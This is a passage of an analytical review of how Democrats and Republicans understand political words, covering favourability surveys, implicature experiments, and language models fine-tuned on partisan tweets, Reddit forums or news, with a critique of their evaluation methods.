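Larger surveys have asked only whether people like a word. Philanthropy for Active Civic Engagement (PACE), an American network of funders, surveyed perceptions of civic language in 2021, 2023 and 2025. More than 5,000 registered voters took part in the latest survey, which Duong describes in *What Americans Think of Words like “Democracy” and “Authoritarianism” In These Times*. The net rating is the percentage of people with a positive impression of a word minus the percentage with a negative one:

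| Word | Net rating, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Freedom | +87 |
| Liberty | +80 |
| Community | +79 |
| Democracy | +63 |
| Patriotism | +58 |
| Diversity | +50 |
| Social justice | +38 |
| Authoritarianism | −40 |

Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents viewed even "social justice", "diversity" and "patriotism" favourably. Every word that PACE had also tested in 2021 became more popular. "Democracy" gained 10 points, "racial equity" 15 and "belonging" 25.

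Ipsos found similar agreement in early 2024, when it surveyed more than 2,000 adults for With Honor, a group that tries to reduce polarisation. The survey covered dozens of names and phrases. According to Axios' *Election-year words that unite, divide Americans*, about nine in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents liked "honesty", "responsibility", "freedom" and "American national parks". "MAGA" and "2nd Amendment" were among the most divisive phrases.

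Favourability ratings measure whether people like a word, not what they mean by it. Democrats and Republicans rate MAGA very differently because they know which movement it is. Nearly everyone could like "freedom" even if half of them meant low taxes and few regulations and the other half meant access to abortion and protection from discrimination. The ratings support the conclusion that Americans of both parties respond warmly to the same civic words, but not Duong's broader conclusion that Americans "continue to share a common civic vocabulary".

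PACE asked one question about what a word covers. It described people in power who use their position to help themselves or their group instead of applying the law equally, and asked which label fitted best. Only 15% chose "authoritarianism", while 52% chose "abuse of power" and 21% chose "corruption". Duong treats the description as a definition of authoritarianism and finds the result surprising. But the description fits a mayor who gives city contracts to relatives, which most people would call corruption. The responses suggest that Americans reserve "authoritarianism" for something more than self-dealing. Duong gives no breakdown by party, so the result doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans differ on what the word covers.

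### What a politician implies

People can also agree on what a word means but interpret a sentence containing it differently. If someone says that Mary ate some of the cookies, most listeners conclude that she did not eat all of them. "Some" does not rule out "all", but listeners assume that a helpful speaker who knew Mary had eaten them all would have said so. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature because it depends on a scale of weaker and stronger words.

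Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, tested whether listeners more often take a weaker word to rule out a stronger one when the speaker is a politician they support. On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, 120 Democratic and Republican voters read short statements attributed to Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each statement contained the weaker adjective from one of 70 pairs, such as "likely" and "certain" or "big" and "gigantic". Participants judged whether the candidate meant, for example, "likely but not certain".

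Voters drew the inference about 14 percentage points more often when the speaker was their own party's candidate (95% confidence interval 12 to 16 points). Gotzner had registered this prediction in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Neither party's voters drew significantly more inferences overall, and neither candidate's statements produced significantly more.

Gotzner argues that people trust their own candidate to be cooperative, so they read more into the candidate's choice of words. A simpler possibility is that people were more willing to say "yes" to a question about a candidate they liked, which would produce the same result because "yes" always meant drawing the inference. Participants did pay attention to the adjectives, and drew the inference more often when the stronger word marked an endpoint, as "certain" does, but they could still have said "yes" more often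 for their own side.

A comparison with an earlier study, which attributed the same sentences to people called John or Mary, fits the trust explanation poorly. Voters drew the inference 34 points more often for their own candidate than the earlier participants had for John and Mary, and 19 points more often even for the opposing candidate. Republicans presumably did not trust Harris more than a stranger. Gotzner suggests that people expect powerful people to choose their words deliberately. The two studies also had different participants, which could account for some of the gap.

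In Dolan (2026), *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently*, Gotzner says that people are "often not even hearing the same message in the first place", but the paper itself leaves open whether voters miss what the other side's candidate implies or understand it but don't accept it. Either way, the participants gave no sign of disagreeing about what "likely" means.

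A central question in Trump's first impeachment was what he meant when he told Ukraine's president, "I'd like you to do us a favor though." According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to understand this as a conditional offer. They disagreed about Trump's intent rather than the meaning of "favor," and their opinions of him probably influenced how they interpreted the sentence.

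### Two descriptions of one event

*Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examines the effects of describing the same event in different words. Across two experiments, 1,121 Democrats and Republicans read liberal, conservative or neutral descriptions of political events. For example, a change to voting rules might be described with the phrase "expand voting rights" (liberal), "reduce election security" (conservative) or "expand mail-in voting" (neutral).

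In the first experiment, participants received descriptions from fictional speakers and a detailed account of each event, which they were told to treat as accurate. They rated speakers who used their own side's language as more trustworthy than neutral speakers, and speakers who used the other side's language as far less trustworthy. Since everyone had the same account, different beliefs about what had happened are unlikely to explain these ratings. Participants were probably reacting to the approval or disapproval that the words expressed and to what the words suggested about the speaker's party.

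People do not always recognise partisan language, however. *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?* reports that participants linked typically Republican words to Republicans, even when the researchers controlled for word sense, but did about as well as chance with typically Democratic words. Walker and colleagues used whole, plainly partisan phrases, so their results may not extend to words that one party merely uses more often.

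Their second experiment tested whether wording changes opinions of the event itself. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more when each group read its own side's description. Giving participants more information about the event weakened the effect but did not remove it, which suggests that wording influences people in two ways. Someone who reads only that a law will "reduce election security" may infer facts about the law, and a detailed account can correct those inferences. The remaining influence is harder to attribute to missing facts and looks more like an effect of connotation.

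How much people know about a subject may also explain why Walker and colleagues found an effect on opinions when Ozer and colleagues found almost none. Americans already know a good deal about Social Security and welfare, so a remark about socialist countries gives them little reason to reconsider those programs. A phrase can affect opinions more when people know about an event only from a one-line description.

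In Walker (2023), *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, participants judged both pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of the same act, such as "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", to be largely truthful and distinct from lies. Readers therefore do not seem to regard the other side's wording as simply false. If so, they probably understand what each phrase refers to and object to how it presents the act.

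### Which words have researchers tested?

Names such as "MAGA" are the clearest examples of words that refer to the same thing for both parties but evoke opposite feelings. The parties' stated definitions differ most clearly for "woke", but those definitions include praise and blame, and the evidence about how people apply the word is mixed. People who feel differently about "socialism" also give different examples of it, and party seems to matter mainly because it is related to those feelings.

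For most other words, surveys have not separated whether people like the word from what they apply it to. Pollsters have asked whether people like "freedom" and "democracy", but both parties could rate these words highly and still disagree about which countries are free or democratic. No published survey seems to have given Democrats and Republicans fully described cases and asked whether "integrity", "racism" or "radical" applies to them. These gaps matter more than a missing survey on "police" would, because almost everyone would agree on who is a police officer, while it is much less clear that Democrats and Republicans would agree on who is a radical.

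## Language models trained on one community's text

Many Republicans wrote about socialism on Twitter in early 2020. A language model trained on their tweets can generate answers in seconds to questions we can no longer go back and ask them, such as whether a tax-funded orchestra is socialism. The answers are useful only if they match what Republicans would have said at the time. A model could also match their opinions without matching how they understand words.

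### How CommunityLM works

Jiang and colleagues built the best-known models of this kind for *CommunityLM*. They started with about 1.07 million active American Twitter users and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The thresholds differ because Twitter had far more Democrats than Republicans, and this choice roughly reproduced the ratio found in a survey. This method identified 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans.

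About three quarters of the users fell into neither group. Someone who followed six Democrats and one Republican senator, for example, was left out. The models therefore learned from people who followed only one side, and the two groups may differ more from each other than ordinary Democrats and Republicans do. Jiang and colleagues checked in February 2022 whom people followed, but used tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020, so anyone who switched sides in between would be in the wrong group.

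After removing very short tweets, the researchers had 4.7 million from Republicans, and they drew a random sample of the same size from the Democrats' tweets. This avoids the unequal amounts of text that affect many comparisons of embeddings. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, on each party's tweets.

To estimate each party's view of labor unions, for example, they had each model complete the phrase "labor unions are the" 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier, a separate program that judges the tone of a text, scored every completion as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). The average is the party's stance score. If 500 completions are positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative, the score is 0.3. If the other party's model scores 0.1, they would predict that the first party likes labor unions more.

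Jiang and colleagues checked these predictions against a survey by the American National Election Studies, which asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate people and groups from 0 to 100. They compared ratings for 16 people, such as Joe Biden and Anthony Fauci, and 14 groups, such as feminists and big business. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the party whose members gave the higher average rating.

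### What the scores amount to

The fine-tuned models were right 97.33% of the time with the best prompt. That is 146 correct predictions out of 150, because Jiang and colleagues ran the test five times on the same 30 items. The average and spread imply that four runs got 29 items right and one got all 30. Simpler methods came close:

| Method, with its best prompt or search term | Average number correct, out of 30 |
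|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning, told which party to speak for | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on each party's tweets | 27.2 |
| Searching the tweets for surnames and group names | 28 |
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning, told which party to speak for | 28 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 29.2 |

The search method collects every tweet that contains a given term, such as "Pelosi", and averages the sentiment of each party's tweets, without using a language model to generate text. The fine-tuned models got a little over one more item right than the search did. The search got "illegal immigrants" and "big business" wrong, while the fine-tuned models got only "White people" wrong.

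Most of the items were easy because the parties' average ratings were far apart. The averages differed by more than 11 points on 25 of the 30 items, and for Donald Trump they were 78 among Republicans and 18 among Democrats. The five smallest gaps were for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people and for Fauci. The fine-tuned models' one regular mistake and both of GPT-3's mistakes were among these five, so only a few items were hard enough to test the better methods.

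The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between fine-tuning and searching. With only the name as a prompt, the fine-tuned models averaged 25.4 correct, because many completions were fragments, such as the name followed by question marks. The average rose to 28.8 with "is" added, 27.4 with "is a", and 29.2 with "is the". Jiang and colleagues compared the prompts on the same 30 items they used to report the result, so the best score probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

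GPT-3's score also depended on the prompt: it was 28 with one prompt and 25 with each of the other three. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (EBanks and Jain, 2026) recommends CommunityLM for mapping partisan worldviews by state or congressional district. It compares CommunityLM's score of 97.29 with GPT-3's 84.02, on a measure that adjusts for the uneven number of items favouring each party. But GPT-3 scored 84.02 with the prompt that worked best for CommunityLM. With its own best prompt, GPT-3 scored 93.50, which reduces the gap from about 13 points to about 4.

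The fine-tuned models' advantage over the surname search also depended on the sentiment classifier. When Jiang and colleagues switched to VADER, which scores text using a list of positive and negative words, both got 28 items right. They prefer their original classifier because VADER misses praise that uses no obviously positive word, such as "big business is the future".

Searching may work so well partly because the fine-tuned models often repeat their training text. About 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in the training tweets, ignoring capitalization. Jiang and colleagues trained the models for ten passes through the tweets, and suggest fewer passes for anyone who wants less repetition.

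A model that copies tweets from its training data can still show what partisans said about Nancy Pelosi, because real partisans wrote those tweets. Copying matters much more for new questions. If no Republican tweeted about tax-funded orchestras, the model has nothing to copy, and its success with Pelosi is weak evidence of how well it would do.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and started each prompt with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The model got between 11 and 16 items right, worse than always answering "Democrats", so separating the text by party was important to CommunityLM's success. The researchers suspect that the two parties' sentiments cancelled out in the mixed text. Another possibility is that people rarely begin a tweet by announcing their party, so the model had little chance to connect the phrase with the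 right opinions.

### Opposed opinions in a shared vocabulary

Jiang and colleagues gave the two models the opening "Dr. Fauci is a". The most probable next word was "hero" (10.4%) for the Democratic model and "liar" (3.0%) for the Republican model. The two sides disagree here using words they understand in the same way, as they do in the YouTube comments about the KKK and Black Lives Matter.

The Republican model's output was also less hostile to Fauci than the comparison suggests. Its third most probable word was "hero", at 2.1%. Republicans in the survey gave him a mildly favorable average rating of 58 out of 100, so "liar" poorly summarizes what they thought of him in April 2020.

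The views of people on Twitter can differ greatly from those of their party, as they did on Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination. Both models rated Yang highly compared with the other politicians, but in the survey Democrats ranked him eleventh of the 16 people and Republicans eighth. The surname search had the same problem. Jiang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the mix of people who use Twitter. Their main test could not detect the error because it checks only which party likes Yang more, which was the Democrats.

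Some of the survey's other items are more likely to mean different things to the two parties. Democrats gave "socialists" an average of 54 and Republicans gave them 24. Ozer and colleagues found that people who dislike socialism tend to think of countries such as Venezuela, while people who like it are more likely to think of Sweden. If everyone in both parties gave Swedish social democrats 54 and Venezuela's rulers 24, the parties would agree about both groups, and the 30-point gap would come entirely from whom they had in mind. The fine-tuned models would be right about "socialists" in this case, and equally right if the parties had the same people in mind and disagreed about them.

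Jiang and colleagues corrected one ambiguity in the survey's wording by changing "whites" and "blacks" to "White people" and "Black people", because the shorter words also appear in the names of a clothing company and television shows. An ambiguity is harder to spot when the parties read the same words differently, since each side may find its own reading obvious.

A phrase can also come mostly from one party. "Illegal immigrants" appeared in 2,233 of the Republican tweets but only 251 of the Democratic ones. Some of those Democrats were probably quoting or mocking Republicans, and many other Democrats would have written "undocumented" instead. The survey used the phrase with all respondents, but a model fine-tuned on Democratic tweets has to infer how Democrats feel about these immigrants partly from the few who used a term that others in the party avoid.

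Scoring both parties' completions with the same sentiment classifier also assumes that a word expresses the same sentiment in both parties. Suppose that 40% of the Democratic model's completions about a politician are clear praise, 30% are clear criticism, and 30% call the politician "the socialist in the race", which these Democrats mean as praise. The correct stance score is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the classifier treats "socialist" as an insult, the score becomes 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2. If the Republican model scores −0.1, the method will rate Republicans as more favorable to the politician than Democrats.

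Errors this large must have been rare in CommunityLM's test, or the models would have got more items wrong. They are a bigger risk for close comparisons and for subjects that people discuss in words such as "woke" or "radical". A researcher could check for them by having members of each party rate the tone of a sample of their own side's tweets.

### Other ways to measure likeness

A model can also be trained on what a community's members read. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, adapted BERT to a week of coronavirus news from one outlet at a time, such as Fox News or National Public Radio. They gave it survey questions as sentences with a blank to fill in. For example, in a sentence saying that requiring most businesses to close was [blank], they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "necessary" and "unnecessary"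 with the answers of people who relied mainly on that outlet.

Across all questions and outlets, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of people choosing each answer. For BERT with no added news, the correlation was 0.27. This unadapted model gives the same score whichever outlet a person follows, so its correlation reflects which answers are popular in general. To judge how much a model has learned about one community, researchers need to account for the base model's performance.

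Chu and colleagues also counted near-synonyms as the same answer, adding together the probabilities of "necessary", "compulsory", "required" and similar words. Without this step, the correlation fell to 0.19. But the grouping treats these words as interchangeable for every audience, and an opponent of the closures could easily call them compulsory but unnecessary.

Models like CommunityLM's can only continue a text, so they are awkward to survey. In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) tried to make community models that answer questions directly. They gave GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, comments from five political forums on Reddit, including r/Liberal and r/Conservative. Each batch covered one topic and contained 50 comments per forum. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions with a short answer for each forum, and the researchers trained smaller models on these. It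 also wrote multiple-choice questions, with each forum's answer, which they used for the test.

As a comparison, He and colleagues gave the same smaller models a persona prompt naming the forum to imitate, without any fine-tuning. The figures are the average percentage of answers that matched GPT-4o's for the political forums, where guessing would get 25%:

| | Llama 3.1, familiar topics | Llama 3.1, new topics | GPT-3.5, familiar topics | GPT-3.5, new topics |
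|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 61.6 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.2 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Both | 63.0 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning alone beat the persona prompt in two of the four comparisons and lost in the other two, and combining them did best in all four. Each forum had only about 23 to 30 test questions, so a single question changes a score by three or four percentage points, and most of the differences in the table are too small to be very informative. General models already contain a good deal of information about well-known forums, so the case for fine-tuning is stronger for communities that have no name to put in a prompt.

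GPT-4o's answer key is a more serious problem. Four people who follow political news read posts from the forums and answered 20 of the multiple-choice questions as they thought each forum would. They agreed with the key on 75% of the questions for r/Liberal, but only 55% for r/Conservative. He and colleagues describe the agreement as strong for most forums, but a model that matched the key perfectly would still have disagreed with these readers on nine of the 20 questions about r/Conservative. The researchers had first tried asking the forums' own members, but moderators deleted the posts and some forums banned the researchers' accounts.

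The test may also exaggerate how much communities differ, because GPT-4o was instructed to write questions that would draw different answers from different forums. He et al. found that r/Liberal and r/Conservative agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and take this as a sign of polarisation. Some of the low agreement must come from leaving out questions on which the forums agree.

For studying word meaning, the method has a drawback that CommunityLM did not have. The smaller models are trained on GPT-4o's short, grammatical summaries of what the community wrote, rather than on the original text. If members of a forum used "socialism" for any tax-funded service, GPT-4o might replace the word with something clearer, or use it in the ordinary sense. The summaries can therefore preserve the community's opinions while losing the way it uses words.

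One of the sample questions does ask about a term, "echo chamber". It asks how members of the forum view the term, with options including "as a necessary evil" and "as something to avoid". The answer would show whether members approve of echo chambers, but not which forums they would call echo chambers.

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) studied six Twitter communities concerned with dieting, body image and eating disorders. For each community, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 of its tweets, keeping the original wording. They then compared new tweets from these models with tweets from an ordinary Llama 3 that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

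The first measure was whether a classifier could tell which community a tweet came from. It was right for 74% of real tweets. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.53 for tweets from the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for tweets from the prompted model. Embeddings showed that the fine-tuned models' tweets were also closer in meaning to the real ones than the prompted model's were for five of the six communities, but much further away for the community discussing weight-loss drugs. An annotator who knew these communities well chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 of 300 pairs.

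Chu and colleagues guarded against copying better than CommunityLM did. They generated tweets on 27 topics that the training tweets rarely mentioned and discarded any output that closely resembled a real tweet. The annotator also considered whether each tweet used the community's special vocabulary properly. This is closer to a test of meaning than a sentiment score is, but it was one of several criteria. A model can also use a slang word in a typical sentence without being able to apply it correctly to a new case.

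The models also answered a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for eating disorders. On its main scale, the model trained on text from a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45, and the model trained on text from a community that opposes them scored 13. One would expect the first model to score higher, but there were no answers from the communities' members to compare with the exact scores.

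More recent studies have added new measures, but none of word meaning. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), for example, evaluates a model fine-tuned on polarised Reddit forums on its fluency, its overlap with real replies and whether its sentiment matches. It also counts r/europe as a left-wing community, so it is unclear whose language some of its training text represents. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models match each community's preferences, using 12,149 items from 6,919 communities.

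Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) found in *RedditPersona* that making a model's replies recognizable as one community's can conflict with making them resemble real comments. They collected 16 million comments from 112 forums about city life, divided the users into communities in five ways, and fine-tuned a model for each division. When they divided users by forum, a classifier could identify the community behind the replies most easily, but the replies as a whole were least like real comments. When they grouped users by what they wrote about, the replies were most like real comments, but their community was hardest to identify.

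A model that is easy to recognise as Republican may therefore exaggerate how Republicans write. Ghaffari and colleagues did not study political parties, and their result does not show that CommunityLM exaggerates. But if a researcher picks the pair of models that differ most clearly and then measures how differently they use a word, the measurement could reflect this exaggeration.

A model can also predict a community's attitudes correctly on average but wrongly in particular cases. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) asked two versions of Google's Gemini to react to news about Covid-19 as members of 207 Reddit forums. Naming the forum made the models much better at predicting which forums were generally more negative. It hardly changed how often they correctly predicted a forum's attitude to a particular article, with accuracy going from 59% to 63% for one version and from 63%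 to 62% for the other. These models were given persona prompts rather than trained on a community's text, but the same gap could affect any model that researchers have checked only against averages, including when it judges whether a word applies to a particular case.

### When a model does not inherit the expected outlook

Training a model for a community does not guarantee that its output will reflect the community's views. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compares Google's Gemma 3 with three versions fine-tuned by other developers. Saiga is for Russian users, while Lapa and MamayLM are for Ukrainian users, although MamayLM comes from a Bulgarian institute.

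Kamińska and Klynina chose ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine, such as whether the Ukrainian state is a Nazi regime. For each one, the models had to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian government's position. With detailed questions in Russian, the average given to the documented position was:

| Model | Average support for the documented position |
|---|---|
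| Gemma 3 (the starting point) | 70% |
| Lapa (for Ukrainian users) | 50.5% |
| MamayLM (for Ukrainian users) | 77.5% |
| Saiga (for Russian users) | 78% |

On the claim about a Nazi regime, Saiga gave the documented position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Their answers listed mostly the same facts, but Saiga's described the Russian government's arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as reasonable points on the other side.

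Only one of the two models made for Ukraine moved towards the Russian position. The other, MamayLM, moved away from it by almost as much as the Russian model, Saiga, did. Kamińska and Klynina describe a paradox in which the Ukrainian model is least resistant to Russian disinformation and the Russian one is most resistant, but the results support only the weaker conclusion that we cannot predict a model's position from the community it is meant to serve.

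Kamińska and Klynina could not explain much about these results because they did not have the models' training texts. They suggest that Lapa may have learned from Ukrainian literature and everyday writing with little political argument, and that Saiga's Russian text may have included a lot of criticism of the government's claims. They also suggest that Lapa may know too little Russian, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lapa was also 12 points below the four models' average when the questions were in Ukrainian.

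The percentages are not very stable. When Gemma was asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it wrote that the evidence for this was significantly stronger but then gave it 35%. When the question was short and conversational, it gave 75%.

Fine-tuning a model towards a national population can also have no consistent effect. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), models fine-tuned towards Germany became more like the country's real population in 21 of 48 comparisons and less like it in 23. The results for Mexico were similar.

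*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on economics text with a consistent left-wing or right-wing slant. Their answers on other subjects also shifted in the direction of that slant. Training on professional advice about investments, revenue forecasts and pricing, where the slant was not obvious, produced about three quarters of the effect.

These findings are compatible, because people who share a language can have any political opinion. Russian text includes both the government's claims and its critics' replies. CommunityLM's tweets are much more like the slanted economics text, since Jiang and colleagues chose the writers by party. We should therefore expect a model trained on one party's tweets to pick up that party's opinions, but it may or may not also pick up the party's definitions.

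### Asking a model what a word covers

*Bridging Dictionary* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers who made CommunityLM, is the closest thing to a test of definitions. It presents an online tool meant to help journalists see how each party uses a word. The tool gives GPT-3.5 up to 50 random tweets containing the word, drawn from CommunityLM's Democratic or Republican collection, and prompts it for a dictionary-style definition. The prompt does not name the party, so GPT-3.5 has to rely mainly on the tweets, though it could often infer the party from them.

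A later version of the tool uses television news. According to EBanks and Jain, its entry for "terrorists" shows that Fox News applied the word mostly to foreign threats such as Hamas and the Taliban, but also to political opponents at home. MSNBC applied it to foreign threats and to Americans on the far right, including participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. This looks like a difference in denotation, as "radicals" did on Reddit, but the channels may just report on different attacks. We would need to describe the same attack to both channels to find out whether they would classify it differently.

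The Bridging Dictionary also lacks a baseline for how much its definitions vary by chance. GPT-3.5 could write different definitions from two random sets of 50 tweets from the same party, and the paper reports no check for this. The evaluation was an interview with one journalist, who found the statistics and summaries helpful. It did not test whether Democrats and Republicans recognised the definitions as their own.

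The tool also uses a general model to interpret partisan text, so it does not show how a model trained on that text would respond. No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked models trained on each party's text to define political words or apply them to described cases. The closest results on applying words to cases come from *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), in which general models given left-wing or right-wing persona prompts classified different posts as hateful.

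A test would be possible even with models that can only continue a text. Researchers could give each model the opening "A tax-funded orchestra is an example of" and record the probability that the next word is "socialism". They could then divide by the base model's probability, as Chu, Andreas and colleagues did with survey answers, to see what the community's text had changed:

score = P(community model) ÷ P(base model)

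They would also need a control, because Republicans use the word more. "Socialist" appeared in 12,606 of CommunityLM's Republican tweets and 3,182 of its Democratic ones, so a Republican model might produce "socialism" more readily after almost any opening. Here is an invented result:

| Opening | Base model | Democratic model | Republican model | Republican score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A tax-funded orchestra is an example of" | 1% | 1% | 4% | 4 |
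| "A family-owned bakery is an example of" | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |

The Republican model is four times as likely as the base model to label the orchestra socialism, and also four times as likely to label the bakery socialism. Training made the model use the word more often, but there is no sign that it applies the word more widely. If the model were 12 times as likely to use the label for the orchestra and still only four times as likely for the bakery, that would be some evidence of a broader definition.

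Researchers should also estimate a noise floor by giving the same cases to two models trained on random halves of one party's tweets. Finally, they would have to give the cases to real Democrats and Republicans, because a clear difference between the models could be an artifact of training rather than a difference between voters.

### Whose meanings should a model use?

If the models passed all of these checks, and the Republican one called the orchestra socialism while the Democratic one did not, some researchers would count this as a success, because a community model is meant to answer as the community would. For example, He and colleagues make this argument about bias in general. They accept that fine-tuning a model on a community's views may make it look more biased, but say they do it only to represent those views accurately for research.

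The argument is at least as strong for word meaning. A campaign might use a model to predict how Republicans will react to an advertisement calling a health plan socialist. If the model reproduces Republican opinions but uses "socialism" as a Democrat would, it will misinterpret what Republicans take the advertisement to mean and predict the wrong reaction. Removing the party's reading of the word would make the model less faithful without making it neutral, since it would still have to apply "socialism" to some things and not to others.

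The objection to models inheriting one community's word meanings applies to models that everyone uses. For example, a model on a city's website might summarise a council meeting and mention "the socialist housing proposal". Some residents will think that the city plans to own the houses, and others that it plans to subsidise rents. Marti and colleagues found that people tend to assume others understand words as they do, so residents are unlikely to ask which meaning is right. The summary misleads some of its readers even if most people in the city use the word in the model's sense. It would be better for the summary to say what the proposal does.

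Critics can also object to a model inheriting word meanings from its training text when it is supposed to represent a group. Members of a party differ a great deal, and a model that gives one Republican definition of "socialism" leaves out the Republicans who disagree with it. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar worry that their own method could erase individual voices, because it predicts a community's opinions instead of asking its members. They reply that the model is only a starting point for understanding a community and no substitute for engaging with it. That answer is reasonable if a researcher goes on to talk to people, but less so if a company uses the model to avoid the expense of doing so.

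The two purposes conflict when someone uses a model to understand another group. Jiang and colleagues hope their work will help people leave their echo chambers, so a Democrat might well use the Republican model to learn why Republicans oppose the health plan. If the model answers "because it's socialism", that may be exactly what a Republican would say, but the Democrat may still misunderstand it. A more useful answer would be that many Republicans call the plan socialism, meaning that taxes would pay for it.

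To explain how the two parties use a word differently, a model has to represent both uses and the differences between them. Fine-tuning on one party's tweets does not teach this, because Republicans, for example, rarely need to explain to each other what they mean by "socialism". A general model trained on both sides' text, as in the Bridging Dictionary, is better suited to the task, provided that the two parties would accept its definitions.

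## Effects on hate speech detection, moderation and other outputs

A hate speech detector is a model that reads a post and decides whether the word "hateful" applies to it. If detectors built on left-leaning and right-leaning text disagree about the same posts, they may have inherited different partisan readings of "hateful". Among published tests of models trained on partisan text, comparing these detectors comes closest to testing denotation, which is the set of things a word applies to.

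### Same labels, different partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) built four hate speech detectors from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained one copy further on left-leaning news, one on right-leaning news, one on left-leaning Reddit forums and one on right-leaning Reddit forums. The four collections were about the same size. To avoid creating hateful models, they first removed text that an existing classifier flagged as hateful.

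The researchers tested whether training on partisan text had changed the models' political leanings by having them respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social scale. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Most of the other shifts were small.

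Feng and colleagues then trained all four models and the original RoBERTa on the same 76,736 posts labelled as hateful or not, and tested them on 63,952 others. They did the same with a smaller collection of political claims labelled true or fake.

The detectors started from the same model and were trained with the same labels and settings, so any consistent difference between them must come from the partisan text. If each party had labelled its own examples, a detector trained on Republicans' labels would have reproduced Republicans' judgments even if the partisan text had taught it nothing. But training on the same labels also makes the detectors more alike in what they classify as hateful, so the experiment may understate how much the models differed before that training.

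Overall, very little survived. These are the percentages correct, averaged over the two classes (hateful and not hateful, or true and fake):

| Partisan text | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.74 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 |

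The hate speech detectors differed more when Feng and colleagues split the posts by the group they attacked. Averaging the two left-leaning and the two right-leaning detectors gives:

| Group attacked | Left-leaning detectors | Right-leaning detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Latino people | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| Women | 87.1 | 86.2 |
| Men | 85.9 | 85.3 |
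| White people | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 88.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, such as men and white people. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. On hatred of men, the right-leaning news detector scored highest of the four (86.93), but the right-leaning Reddit detector scored by far the lowest (83.69). On hatred of Christians, the two Reddit detectors tied, so the right-leaning advantage comes entirely from the news detector.

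The detectors disagreed, for example, about a post that called for a new nationalism because the alt-right had come to tolerate "race mixing" with Asians. The left-leaning detectors flagged it and the right-leaning ones did not. The reverse happened with a joke about priests abusing children, which the data set counts as hatred of Christians.

The detectors' results may differ for reasons other than having learned different meanings of "hateful". Left-leaning forums may discuss insults against Black people more often, in which case a model trained on them would recognise more of those insults without applying a broader definition of "hateful". The right-leaning Reddit text may also be poor training material. The detector trained on it had the lowest or joint lowest score for eight of the ten groups in the study, including men, which looks more like a general weakness than the effect of a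 political outlook.

Two controls would help. A detector built on the politically neutral text that Feng and colleagues also collected would show the effect of further training by itself. Two detectors built on random halves of the left-leaning text would show whether differences of one or two points could arise by chance.

The misinformation results are even harder to connect with meaning. Left-leaning detectors caught more falsehoods from right-leaning media and missed more from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while right-leaning detectors did the reverse. For example, the right-leaning detectors accepted Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, and the left-leaning ones accepted a claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint, although the data set labels both as fake. The detectors may all use "fake" in the same sense and differ only in which claims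 they treat as plausible. The scores for single outlets also seem to rest on very few items. The left-leaning news detector's scores of 93.10% for Fox News and 82.35% for the Washington Times match 27 out of 29 and 14 out of 17.

### Personas and the threshold for "hateful"

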